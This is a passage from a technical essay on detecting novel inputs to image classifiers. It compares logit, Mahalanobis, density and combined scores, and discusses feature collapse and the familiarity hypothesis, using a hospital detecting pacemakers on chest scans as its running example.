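The determinant is 1 when the two representations are unrelated and about 0.02 when $k=0.99$, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving representations together. An ordinary classifier isn't trained to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, but it has no such penalty pushing it towards collapse.

One remedy is to require the representation to preserve distances approximately:

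$$c_1\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|f(x)-f(x')\|\;\le\;c_2\|x-x'\| .$$

The lower limit rules out exact collapse. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the new images, one Gaussian-process method had an AUROC of 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. The comparison also changed the network's architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. The lower limit guarantees little for a pacemaker, which changes only a small patch of pixels. As a result, $\|x-x'\|$ may be much smaller than the distance between two ordinary patients, and the limit allows the difference in representation to be just as small.

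*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a way to rule out collapse for a given set of new inputs. If a new input has the same representation as a familiar one, any estimate of how common their representation is in the training data must be the same for both. So if the estimates for new and familiar inputs don't overlap, no collapse has occurred among the inputs tested. Overlap does not prove collapse, because two different representations can be equally common.

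Collapse is also partly desirable. *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Networks Activations* (2020) describes it as the downside of a useful property of classifiers, which is that they ignore features irrelevant to their task. If pacemakers have no bearing on effusion, a network that gives a scan the same representation with or without a pacemaker will diagnose it equally well. This makes the classifier more robust, but it also means the hospital can't detect the pacemaker from the representation.

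### Dogs that look like cats

Li and colleagues produced a severe case with ordinary photographs. They trained a network to classify CIFAR-10 images of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. When they then gave it images of dogs, the representations overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, and a detector based on Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537.

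A network trained to tell cats from airplanes and trucks may not detect dogs as new, because it can rely on fur, legs or a face, which dogs also have. It would need the differences between cats and dogs only if it had to separate those two classes. A network trained on several kinds of animal might easily detect the same dogs, so whether a new feature goes unnoticed depends on the training classes as well as on the feature.

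A network can also make confident mistakes when a new input shares learned features with a training class. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a small network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. The network had learned only the features that distinguish trucks from cars, and those features put the dogs on the truck side of its decision boundary.

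### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors still succeed on many new classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) proposed that detectors based on the classifier's largest logit succeed mainly because familiar features are missing, and hardly at all because new ones are present. They call this the familiarity hypothesis.

The classifier's last layer computes the logit for class $k$ as a weighted sum,

$$\ell_k=\sum_j w_{kj}h_j ,$$

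where $h_j$ is the activation of learned feature $j$. Suppose each learned feature is active when its pattern appears and 0 otherwise. A picture of a new kind of object contains fewer of the patterns that any known class needs, so fewer terms with positive weights are active and every logit tends to be low. A detector that flags inputs whose largest logit is low will catch the new object, even if no learned feature responds to anything new about it.

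Dietterich and Guyer trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, tested it on all ten, and counted how many learned features each image activated. On average, about 10 features had an activation above 1 for images of known classes, compared with about 6 for the new classes. The new classes had fewer strong activations at every threshold except the very lowest. That fits the hypothesis, but the counts don't show whether the object or the background accounts for the difference.

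#### Blurring the object

To find out, they used photographs from PASCAL VOC, a dataset that marks the outline of each object. They kept images with a single object and trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs, birds and trains, adding many training images from ImageNet. They treated seven other classes, including cats, buses and sofas, as new. They then blurred only the object in each known-class image and recorded how each activation changed.

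A learned feature indicates that something in the object is present if blurring lowers the feature's activation on average, and that something is absent if blurring raises it. Combining this distinction with the sign of the feature's weight gives four types of feature.

| Type | Activation when the object is blurred | Weight | Effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Falls | Positive | Falls |
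| Negative absence | Rises | Negative | Falls |
| Negative presence | Falls | Negative | Rises |
| Positive absence | Rises | Positive | Rises |

When a picture contains wings, a learned wing feature might raise the "bird" logit and, through a negative weight, lower the "dog" logit.

The types make the hypothesis testable because they distinguish different ways a new object could lower the largest logit. It might fail to activate positive presence features, as the hypothesis predicts, or it might strongly activate learned features with negative weights, which would mean the detector was responding to something in the new object. For each new image, Dietterich and Guyer compared each learned feature's contribution to the predicted class's logit, $w_{kj}h_j$, with its average contribution in known images of that class. They then added up the shortfalls by type.

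For the new image with the lowest top logit, positive presence features contributed 6.23 to the shortfall, negative absence features 1.11, negative presence features 0.13 and positive absence features 0.05. The first two types, which signal missing familiar features, account for about 98% of the total. Across all 857 new images, positive presence features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score. In the new images that the detector scored as most familiar, these features contributed more than they did in an average image of the known class.

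This is good evidence about the largest logit, but it doesn't cover every learned feature. The four types depend on how learned features behave on known images, and they exclude features that blurring hardly affects. The calculation would therefore leave out a learned feature that is inactive on every known image but responds to a new object. After training with weight decay, that feature's weight would probably be close to zero, so it would barely change the logit. But the feature would still be part of the representation, where a different detector could find it.

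#### Hiding a familiar object

If the detector responds to missing familiar features, hiding a known object should make its image look new. Dietterich and Guyer tested this with the blurred photographs. The AUROC for separating intact known objects from new ones was 0.671 (95% confidence interval 0.642 to 0.700). When blurred known objects replaced the intact ones, the AUROC fell to 0.540 (0.509 to 0.571), so the detector could barely distinguish hidden known objects from visible new ones.

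The blur could itself count as a new feature, in which case a detector would be right to flag it. The experiment can't exclude that the network responded to the blur as such, but the breakdown by type makes it more likely that the score changed simply because blurring removes the activations that account for most of it. The detector was also weak before blurring, with an AUROC of 0.671.

### Two errors, and where a pacemaker falls

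If the hypothesis is right, a detector will raise a false alarm when something hides part of a familiar object, and it will miss a new object that appears beside an intact familiar one. A small calculation shows both errors. Suppose the logit for effusion is $2h_1+h_2$, where $h_1$ responds to fluid at the base of the lung and $h_2$ to a blurred edge of the diaphragm. Effusion has the largest logit in every row below, and the detector flags a scan if that logit is under 5.

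| Scan | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Logit | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary effusion | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Same scan, with the lung base partly hidden | 1 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Same scan, with a pacemaker | 3 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Same scan, with a pacemaker that resembles fluid | 4 | 2 | 10 | No |

The second row shows a false alarm if the purpose is to find new features. The flag may still be useful, because a scan with a hidden lung base is harder to diagnose.

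A pacemaker belongs in the third or fourth row. It normally sits in the upper chest and leaves most of both lungs visible, so the signs that the classifier relies on are still there. The pacemaker is added to a familiar object, whereas the dogs and sofas in the experiments above replaced it, so good results on new classes are weak evidence about pacemakers. In the fourth row, the pacemaker activates a learned feature and makes the scan look more ordinary than one without a pacemaker.

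The available measurements are consistent with this prediction. In Anthony and Kamnitsas's CheXpert experiment, the largest softmax probability, which is closely related to the largest logit, was little better than chance at detecting pacemakers with either of two networks. Patients with pacemakers may also differ from other patients in age or illness, which could explain even this small advantage over chance.

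### Measuring what information survives

A detector may perform poorly because the representation contains no trace of the new feature, or because the detector fails to use the trace that is there. Li and colleagues separate these explanations with what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained on the representations of familiar and new images, with labels saying which is which, and tested on images it has not seen. The oracle estimates how well a detector could do if it had such labels, which no real detector has.

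The experiments used four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of new images: unrelated ImageNet-style classes, textures, and plants and animals. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate new from familiar. The remainder, $1-\text{AUROC}_{\text{oracle}}$, is called irreducible error because no detector working from the representation could remove it. It fell slowly as networks got larger. For the hardest new images, it was still above 5% with ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from across the internet.

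A linear oracle gives a lower limit on the information available for telling new inputs from familiar ones, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for its error. If familiar representations surrounded the new ones, a linear classifier would have an AUROC of about 0.5, while distance from the centre would separate the two groups perfectly.

Garrepalli had used a more flexible oracle three years earlier, a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. He also trained a second network with the new classes included and ran the oracle on its representation, which indicates how much training on those classes could improve the representation. The AUROCs below are for ordinary softmax training, with the better of two oracle designs where both are available.

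| New classes | Largest logit | Oracle, ordinary representation | Oracle, representation trained with the new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in CIFAR-10, beside 6 known | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| 20 in CIFAR-100, beside 80 known | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, the largest logit falls 0.13 short of the oracle's result on the same representation, and training with the new classes adds a further 0.08. More of the loss therefore comes from the score than from the representation, so Garrepalli recommends working on better scores first.

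The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. Including the new classes in training barely helped, which suggests that their absence was not the main problem. Garrepalli suggests that with 80 known classes, a new class is more likely to share features with at least one of them. The networks were also only about 56% accurate on the known classes, so their representations may have been poor for every purpose. By his description, the second network trained on all the data, including the test images, which would make the 0.987 on CIFAR-10 optimistic.

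The two analyses differ more in emphasis than in findings. Li and colleagues stress what the representation lacks, but they too found that existing detectors fell well short of the oracle. Much of the gap came from directions in the representation that don't help distinguish new images from familiar ones but still count towards the Mahalanobis distance. When Li and colleagues used both familiar and new images to pick the most useful directions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average.

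### Is familiarity detection inevitable?

Dietterich and Guyer think that a network that learns its representation without the new classes seems bound to detect them by the absence of familiar features. They compare networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment that were raised seeing only vertical or only horizontal lines. When an experimenter shook a rod held in the orientation a kitten had never seen, the kitten ignored it.

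The oracle AUROC of 0.905 shows that new classes differ clearly from familiar ones in the representation, but the difference could consist of weakened or missing familiar features. Suppose that a new class activates the fur feature at half its usual strength and the wheels feature not at all. An oracle could learn to recognise that combination even if no learned feature responds to anything new. A high oracle score therefore doesn't establish that the representation registers the new feature.

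Pacemakers provide a better test because the lungs stay in view. On the network's last hidden layer, the Mahalanobis detector of Anthony and Kamnitsas had an AUROC of 0.571 for unseen pacemakers. When they measured the distance after every operation in the network, the best position gave 0.751. With a second network, the figures were 0.558 and 0.764. The detector used the pacemaker scans only to choose the best position, so a good deal of information that distinguishes these scans must have reached that point. In both networks the best position was in the last of four stages, so the information was still present late in the network.

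A difference between scans with and without a device could reflect the patients and not the device. Anthony and Kamnitsas avoided this problem by using artificial objects. They trained a network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then added a grey square at a random position to familiar test scans, so that the altered and original scans differed only in the square. The square was much easier to detect from the network's earlier layers than from its last hidden layer, and larger squares were easier to detect. Because the square covers some of the scan, part of the signal may come from the missing familiar content. A white ring, which covers less, was also detectable, though most clearly at a different depth in the network.

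The information may still be present at the last hidden layer, even though AUROC falls there. Later layers can't add information about the scan, but they can keep it in a form that Mahalanobis distance captures poorly. Training an oracle at both depths would show whether the information was lost or kept in such a form.

*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) hypothesizes that information is also lost at the last step, when the classifier's small weights suppress learned features that don't help to separate the known classes but could help to identify unknown ones. The paper calls this the attenuation hypothesis. If a learned feature has an activation of 5 on pacemaker scans and a weight of 0.01, it adds only 0.05 to the logit, and a detector that uses only logits will miss it. The COSTARR detector compares the learned features before and after weighting, so it checks for unfamiliar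 features as well as missing familiar ones. Removing either set of features made the detector worse, and the complete version outperformed earlier methods on several architectures.

The familiarity hypothesis therefore describes detectors that rely on logits better than it describes networks. A network can respond to a feature it never saw in training, because learned features for edges, brightness and texture respond to new objects too. But it gives no basis for treating one such response as important and another as ordinary variation. The directions that Li and colleagues found most useful for one set of new images made detection worse on the others. In one of the CheXpert networks, pacemakers were detected best after the 51st operation, but when Anthony and Kamnitsas trained the same kind of network only on men, women's scans were detected best after the 44th. A hospital that doesn't know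 what its training data lack can't tell in advance which directions or which operation to use.

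## How standard detection scores respond to a new feature

Most detectors do not test for new features directly, so they can flag a scan for containing a pacemaker only if the pacemaker changes the scan's score. The main families of scores use different parts of the network, so the same scan can get an ordinary score from one and an extreme score from another.

### Scores from the logits

Let $\ell_k$ be the logit for class $k$ and $p_k$ its softmax probability. Three common scores, with signs chosen so that higher means more anomalous, are

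$$s_{\text{prob}}=-\max_k p_k,\qquad s_{\text{logit}}=-\max_k \ell_k,\qquad s_{\text{energy}}=-\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}.$$

The maximum softmax probability, Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, depends only on the differences between logits. With two classes, logits of 10 and 8 give a top probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 3 and 1. A scan that activates every familiar feature weakly can therefore still get a confident diagnosis. The largest logit distinguishes these two cases because it falls from 10 to 3. The energy score uses all the logits, but with $K$ classes it never differs from the largest-logit score by more than $\log K$, which is 1.10 for three diagnoses.

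A hospital that uses one of these scores in effect measures how strongly the scan supports a known diagnosis, and hopes that new features make the diagnosis harder to determine.

### Distances between representations

Other scores use the representation $h$, the vector of learned features from which the classifier computes its logits. The Mahalanobis score is

$$s_{\text{Maha}}=\min_k\,(h-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_k),$$

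where $\mu_k$ is the average representation of class $k$ in training and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the score is a sum of squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations. It treats every class as a Gaussian cloud of the same shape.

A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance from $h$ to the closest training representations, or to the $k$-th closest. This avoids the Gaussian assumption, as *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) notes. Both methods check whether the network has produced a similar representation before.

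### One example with three scans

Suppose a classifier assigns each scan one of two diagnoses and represents it with three coordinates. The class means are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and the variances are 1, 1 and 0.01. The two logits are the first two coordinates, so the third has no effect on the diagnosis. If the familiar scans follow Gaussians with these means and variances, each threshold below flags about 5% of them.

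| Scan | Representation | Top probability (flag below 0.84) | Largest logit (flag below 2.4) | Energy (flag above −2.5) | Squared distance (flag above 7.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little that is familiar | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.50 | 0.5 | −1.2 | 12.5 |
| Pacemaker that the network discards | (3.8, 0.2, 0) | 0.97 | 3.8 | −3.8 | 0.08 |
| Pacemaker that moves only the third coordinate | (4, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 4 | −4.0 | 100 |

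Every score flags the scan that has few familiar features. This scan lacks the signs of either diagnosis, so both logits are low, and it lies far from both class means. The familiarity hypothesis describes this case.

In an example of feature collapse, the network discards the information about the pacemaker in the scan, and no score flags it. The scan lies closer to a class mean than more than 99% of familiar scans do.

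When the pacemaker moves only the third coordinate, the logits are the same as those of an average scan, so all three logit scores miss it. The Mahalanobis distance catches it because the pacemaker shifts that coordinate by 1, which is ten standard deviations. In ordinary distance, the scan is 1 unit from its class mean, closer than about 60% of familiar scans are to theirs. If the third coordinate had a variance of 1 in training, the squared Mahalanobis distance would be 1 and the detector would miss the pacemaker. If the hospital wants to find wrong diagnoses, flagging this scan is a false alarm, because the third coordinate cannot change the diagnosis.

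The logit scores can also disagree. Suppose a pacemaker resembles the signs of the first diagnosis and moves an average scan with the second diagnosis from (0, 4, 0) to (4, 4, 0). The two diagnoses now tie, so the top probability falls to 0.50 and a detector that uses this probability flags the scan. The largest logit is still 4, and the energy score drops from −4.0 to −4.7, which makes the scan appear more familiar. The squared distance is 16, so the Mahalanobis detector also flags the scan.

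### The largest logit compared with the Mahalanobis distance

Dietterich and Guyer compared the largest logit with the Mahalanobis distance as detection scores in 2022. They expected the largest logit to do better because it uses only the learned features that matter for a particular class, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses them all. The results matched this expectation. With six CIFAR-10 classes known and four new, the AUROC was 0.883 for the largest logit and 0.597 for the Mahalanobis distance. On a difficult set of new classes for networks trained on ImageNet, the AUROCs were 0.732 and 0.515.

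More recent results often reverse the order. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) tested 44 image networks on five sets of new images, with thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images. On average, the largest logit missed 49.0% of new images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 42.5%. The Mahalanobis distance missed fewer on 36 of the networks. It did much worse on a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive method, which pulls together the representations of images from the same class. On that network, it missed 95.5% of new images, while the largest logit missed 48.4%.

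Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of new images. Dietterich and Guyer used new classes drawn from the same datasets as the known ones. Müller and Hein included a set of similar classes called SSB-Hard, but also photographs of textures, plants and animals. The table shows the share of new images that two of their networks missed. The last column is for their modified version of the Mahalanobis distance.

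| Network | New images | Largest logit | Mahalanobis | Normalised Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Similar classes | 51.1% | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Textures | 40.7% | 30.4% | 26.5% |
| SwinV2-B | Similar classes | 52.6% | 81.4% | 62.0% |
| SwinV2-B | Textures | 47.7% | 41.5% | 28.7% |

On similar classes, the largest logit still beats the unmodified distance on both networks. The 2022 result therefore seems to hold under conditions like its own, but it is not a general ranking. The newer networks are also larger, and many were trained on far more images than Dietterich and Guyer's networks.

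#### Why the distance works on some networks and fails on others

Müller and Hein trace many of the failures to the length of the representation vector. In some networks, this length varies widely among familiar images, both within and between classes. Images with long vectors then get large distances and images with short vectors get small ones, whether or not they are new.

The example scan at (0.5, 0.5, 0) has a short vector, and the detector flagged it only because the familiar scans were tightly grouped around means of length 4. If the familiar scans' vector lengths varied so much that the first two variances were 16, the example scan's squared distance would be 12.5/16, or about 0.8, and the detector would miss it. Similarly, a single-colour image activates few learned features in a real network, so its vector is short and its distance is often small.

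The remedy is to divide each representation by its length before computing means, covariance and distances. The example scan becomes (0.71, 0.71, 0), which points midway between the two classes. This normalisation reduced the average share of missed images from 42.5% to 34.9%, and the normalised distance beat the largest logit on all 44 networks. It also helped with simple artificial images such as noise and plain colours. On SwinV2-B, the original distance missed at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 such tests, while the normalised distance missed fewer than 10% in every test.

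The training procedure affects detection even when the architecture and data stay the same. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) applied 21 scores to 56 versions of a ResNet-50, each trained differently on ImageNet. No score was best in every case. Average detection performance improved with classification accuracy up to the level of the standard version, then declined slightly among more accurate versions. Some modern training methods, such as blending pairs of images, narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased the overlap between familiar and new images. This worsened detection more for scores based on outputs than for scores based on the geometry of the representation.

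A developer who changes the training procedure to gain a little accuracy should test the detector again. The choice of score may matter less for detecting pacemakers, since the largest probability and the Mahalanobis distance at the last hidden layer were both little better than chance in the CheXpert experiment.

### Directions that add only noise

Li and colleagues argue that better versions of these scores cannot fix the underlying problem, because the scores measure something other than whether an input comes from a new distribution. For the Mahalanobis distance, they divide the error into two main parts: the oracle's error, which they attribute to indistinguishable features, and the error from irrelevant features, which are directions that don't help detection but still add to the distance.

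Irrelevant directions can make a detector miss a new feature that the representation clearly encodes. Suppose a representation has 512 uncorrelated coordinates and a pacemaker shifts one of them by three standard deviations. A detector that used only that coordinate would have an AUROC of 0.98. The squared Mahalanobis distance instead sums the squares of all 512 standardized coordinates. For familiar scans, this sum averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32. The pacemaker raises it by only 9 on average, so the AUROC falls to about 0.58.

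Li and colleagues estimated this loss in real networks by keeping only the directions in which familiar and new images together varied most. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 and 256 directions and used the number that gave the best detection. In two vision transformers trained on ImageNet, irrelevant directions accounted for nearly all of the gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

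Attempts to find the irrelevant directions from familiar data alone have had mixed results. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a second distance, measured from the overall mean of the training data, so that variation common to all classes counts less. In tests by Li and colleagues, this improved detection with convolutional networks but did little for transformers, and sometimes made their detection worse.

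### Uncertain inputs and new inputs

A logit score can fail even if the representation separates new inputs from familiar ones, because it measures uncertainty about the label, and a familiar input can have an uncertain label. For example, many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ImageNet classes but have only one official label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to identify these photographs and found that networks were much less confident about them than about other familiar images. The AUROC for distinguishing these photographs from images of new classes was around 0.6.

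In a hospital, a familiar type of scan might show early signs of both pneumonia and effusion. Its two largest logits could be nearly equal, giving it a top probability near 0.5, like that of a scan with few familiar features. A detector based on that probability would flag both scans. Sending the ambiguous scan to a radiologist is sensible, but if the hospital counts flags to estimate how many unfamiliar patients it receives, the estimate will be too high.

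The opposite error occurs when the classifier confidently labels a new input. Li and colleagues gave ImageNet networks photographs of striped textures, a category that ImageNet lacks. The networks were about as confident on many of these as on familiar images, and all the logit scores tested performed close to chance. This may be because stripes strongly activate features the networks learned to use for striped animals or objects. If so, the error is the same as mistaking a pacemaker's brightness for fluid.

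Stripes were unusually hard to detect, but the scores often missed other new inputs too. Across 14 networks and three sets of new images, the largest probability missed an average of 66.5% of the new images when its threshold was set to flag 5% of familiar ones. The largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the predicted probabilities each missed more than 60%. For a language model that classifies pairs of sentences, the same scores missed about 95% of one new dataset.

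### Disagreement between networks

Ensembles offer a way to separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. The developer trains $M$ networks from different starting weights and compares their predictions $p_1,\dots,p_M$. If $H$ is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, then

$$\underbrace{H\!\left(\frac1M\sum_{m}p_m\right)}_{\text{total uncertainty}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average uncertainty}}+\ \text{disagreement}.$$

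If two networks each give effusion a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69 and the disagreement is 0. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average prediction and total uncertainty are the same, but the disagreement is 0.37. The first pattern suggests an ambiguous scan, while the second suggests that the training data did not determine the answer.

Disagreement can reveal a pacemaker if each network in an ensemble responds to it in an arbitrary way. In the earlier logistic regression, starting weights of 0.3 and −0.3 gave probabilities of 0.99 and 0.27 for the same patient, so an ensemble of those two models has a disagreement of 0.35. With strong weight decay, neither model would still respond to the pacemaker, so both would give about 0.88 and the disagreement would vanish. Disagreement would also be low if all the networks responded to the pacemaker as they do to fluid.

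Li and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Bayesian methods, which ensembles approximate, represent uncertainty about the network's weights as a probability distribution. This distribution narrows as familiar data accumulate, and with unlimited data it would shrink to a point. The disagreement would then be zero on every input, including unfamiliar ones. In an experiment, Li and colleagues trained the last layer of a network to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and approximated the distribution over that layer's weights with a Gaussian. As they added training images, the distribution narrowed and detection worsened, until it was close to that of a single network.

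The objection holds only if familiar data eventually determine every weight that a new input will use. This is not true of the logistic regression, whose pacemaker input is 0 on every training scan. A million more such scans would leave a Bayesian model as uncertain about the pacemaker weight as it was at the start.

The assumption holds if the input varies even slightly. Suppose the weight starts with a standard deviation of 0.3, the input has a variance of 0.01 in training, and each scan is moderately informative (with $p(1-p)$ averaging 0.1). The standard deviation of the weight falls to about 0.22 after 10,000 scans and 0.03 after a million. In a deep network, learned features for edges and brightness vary constantly on familiar scans, so the weights on the features that a pacemaker activates are probably well determined by the end of training. The objection applies to most of these features,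 but not to a unit that stayed inactive throughout training.

### How probable an input is

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves, so it can estimate the density $p(x)$ of a new scan under the training distribution. The score is $-\log p(x)$, which is higher when the model estimates that such scans were rarer in training. It doesn't depend on a classifier and may appear to measure exactly what the hospital needs to know.

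For text, the usual version is perplexity,

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right),$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_T$ are the words or word fragments. Because it is an average, it can hide a single surprise. If a language model gives each word in a 100-word radiology report a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If one of the words is "pacemaker" and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, the perplexity rises only to 2.13.

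Li and colleagues point out that density is not the probability of novelty. Let $q(x)$ be the density of new inputs and $\pi$ the share of deployment inputs that are new. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{new}\mid x)}{P(\text{familiar}\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Knowing $p(x)$ is not enough, because $q(x)$ may be smaller still.

In one example, each input is a single measurement. Familiar inputs have a Gaussian density $p$ with mean 0, and new inputs have a Gaussian density $q$ with mean 2, both with variance 1. The density ratio is then $q(x)/p(x)=e^{2x-2}$.

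| $x$ | Familiar density $p(x)$ | Ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 7.4 |

A density detector scores −3 as more anomalous than 2, although −3 almost certainly comes from the familiar distribution. With a perfect model of the familiar data, its AUROC is 0.855. If the model wrongly places the familiar mean at −1, the AUROC rises to 0.919. Li and colleagues note that as the modelled mean moves towards minus infinity, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921, even though the model's error on the familiar data grows without limit.

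The example is correct, but it relies on knowing that new inputs are on the right. If the new inputs had mean −2 instead, the perfect model would still have an AUROC of 0.855, while the model centred on −1 would have 0.5. A hospital that doesn't know what its training data lack has no reason to shift the mean either way, so the accurate model is a reasonable choice. The example shows that fitting familiar data better doesn't necessarily improve detection, but it doesn't give the hospital a better method.

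Density also depends on how one records the data. Suppose a brightness $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If the software stores $x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2x)$, which is 5 for a dark image with $x=0.1$ and 0.56 for a bright one with $x=0.9$. The bright images now appear more anomalous than the dark ones, even though the images haven't changed. The ratio $q/p$ stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor.

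The score also depends on the level of detail the model learns. In another example from Li and colleagues, the training data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any one dog breed about a hundredth of the probability of a cat breed, so it rates every dog as far more unusual than every cat. This ranking makes no sense if the aim is to detect animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

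Some detectors measure typicality instead of density, checking whether an input has the summary statistics of ordinary familiar inputs. The result depends on which statistic the designer chooses. For example, a random vector of 10,000 independent standard Gaussian values nearly always has a length close to 100, so a vector of zeros is highly atypical in length even though it has the highest density. But the same vector is typical if the statistic is the average of the values.

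#### Experiments with density models

Fit and detection also conflict on real images. The Mahalanobis distance corresponds to a density model in which each class is a Gaussian. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the model's covariance with the identity matrix, which treats every direction alike. As the model's fit to familiar ImageNet representations worsened, its AUROC on new ImageNet classes rose steadily.

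The same change to an identity covariance would make the detector miss one of the three example scans, the one at (4, 0, 1), because its squared distance would fall from 100 to 1. Dividing by the variance helps the detector catch a new feature in a direction that hardly varied in training, but can hurt when that direction varied a lot.

Large generative models have the same problem. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a model that generates images by removing noise step by step, and used its training loss as the score. The score detected unfamiliar plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on textures. The model often reconstructed noisy texture photographs accurately despite never having trained on them, perhaps because it had learned to continue simple local patterns. A model that can reconstruct the edges of ribs might reconstruct the edges of a pacemaker equally well.

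### Combining scores

Since the logit scores and the distance miss different scans in the three-scan example, a detector could use both. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *GHOST*, divide the largest logit by the total deviation from the predicted class:

$$\gamma=\frac{\ell_{k}}{\sum_d |h_d-\mu_{k,d}|/\sigma_{k,d}},$$

where $k$ is the predicted class and $\sigma_{k,d}$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $d$ within it. A low $\gamma$ indicates novelty. The scan with little that is familiar gets 0.5/4, or about 0.13. The scan whose pacemaker moves the third coordinate gets 4/10, or 0.4, and only about 1% of familiar scans score lower than that. The scan whose pacemaker the network discards gets 3.8/0.4, or 9.5, so the combined score misses it as well.

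In the paper's own tests, the combined score did better on most datasets. With a large vision transformer and one varied set of new images, its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the largest probability and 0.82 for the largest logit. With a convolutional network and photographs of places, it scored 0.827, slightly below the largest probability's 0.832. It also did poorly on an older network, DenseNet-121, whose learned features fitted the Gaussian assumption less well. The main comparisons leave out the Mahalanobis distance, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from combining two scores and how much from measuring deviations.

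Li and colleagues tested the idea more simply. They put the Mahalanobis distance and the largest probability on the same scale and added them. For some networks, the sum did better on textures than either score alone, but it had no clear advantage on new ImageNet classes or on plants and animals. ViM, an established combined score, was also inconsistent. In Müller and Hein's tests, it missed 41.9% of new images on average, almost the same as the 42.5% for the Mahalanobis distance alone.

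Combining scores into one number can also discard useful information. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) found that detectors for a CIFAR-10 network separated several kinds of new image from familiar ones, but the scores of the different kinds overlapped heavily, so a score was a poor indicator of the kind of change. A hospital that kept the logit and distance scores separate could tell some cases apart. When the distance is large, low logits suggest that familiar signs are missing, while normal logits suggest that something has been added without affecting the diagnosis.

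### How far the criticism reaches

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting new classes from a supervised classifier's outputs or representation is often not a sensible aim. Their argument shows that the standard scores measure something other than novelty. The scores may still be useful, just as a thermometer helps doctors detect infection because infections often cause fever. Their usefulness depends on how often the new inputs the hospital cares about change the score.

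Standard detection scores often detect new classes. Müller and Hein tested networks on NINCO, a collection of images of new objects that they and a colleague had earlier checked by hand for familiar ones. With thresholds that flagged 5% of familiar images, the best network missed only 18.4% of the NINCO images. That network had first trained on a much larger collection of images, so some of the objects may not have been entirely new to it. The familiarity hypothesis would explain such successes.

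Some apparent failures come from faulty tests, as Balachandran found in the preprint *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026). A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 0.326 on memos, far below chance. The benchmark treated memos as new, but the network had trained on them and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the same detector reached 0.911, and a plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937.

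The corrected tests still support the main claim of Li and colleagues. Across 19 settings without the fault, a linear classifier trained on labelled familiar and new examples had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such labels matched it. The gap was small for memos, where the classifier reached 0.985, but large for online discussions about Mac hardware, where it reached 0.882 and the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60. Balachandran suggests that dividing by the variance partly explains the gap, because it shrinks the directions in which familiar inputs vary most, and those directions may contain the signs of novelty.

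The criticism is strongest for changes that should not affect the label, such as a new scanner. Li and colleagues observe that a good classifier makes the same predictions despite such changes, so a detector based on those predictions would improve only as the classifier got worse.

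## Methods that look for novelty itself

A detector can avoid this conflict by using information that the diagnosis doesn't need. A developer can train the network to keep more of that information, or build a detector that measures what the learned features don't capture. A developer who has examples of unfamiliar inputs can also train on them.

### Training on extra classes

The network that confused dogs with cats had not been trained to tell them apart, so training on more classes might help. An experiment in the paper that proposed the familiarity hypothesis tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. It treated 10 classes as known and 10 as new, and compared a network trained on the known classes alone with one trained on the known classes plus the remaining 80. The score for both networks was the largest logit among the 10 known classes, so the extra classes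 could help only by changing the learned features. Adding them raised the average AUROC over five random splits from 0.757 to 0.886.

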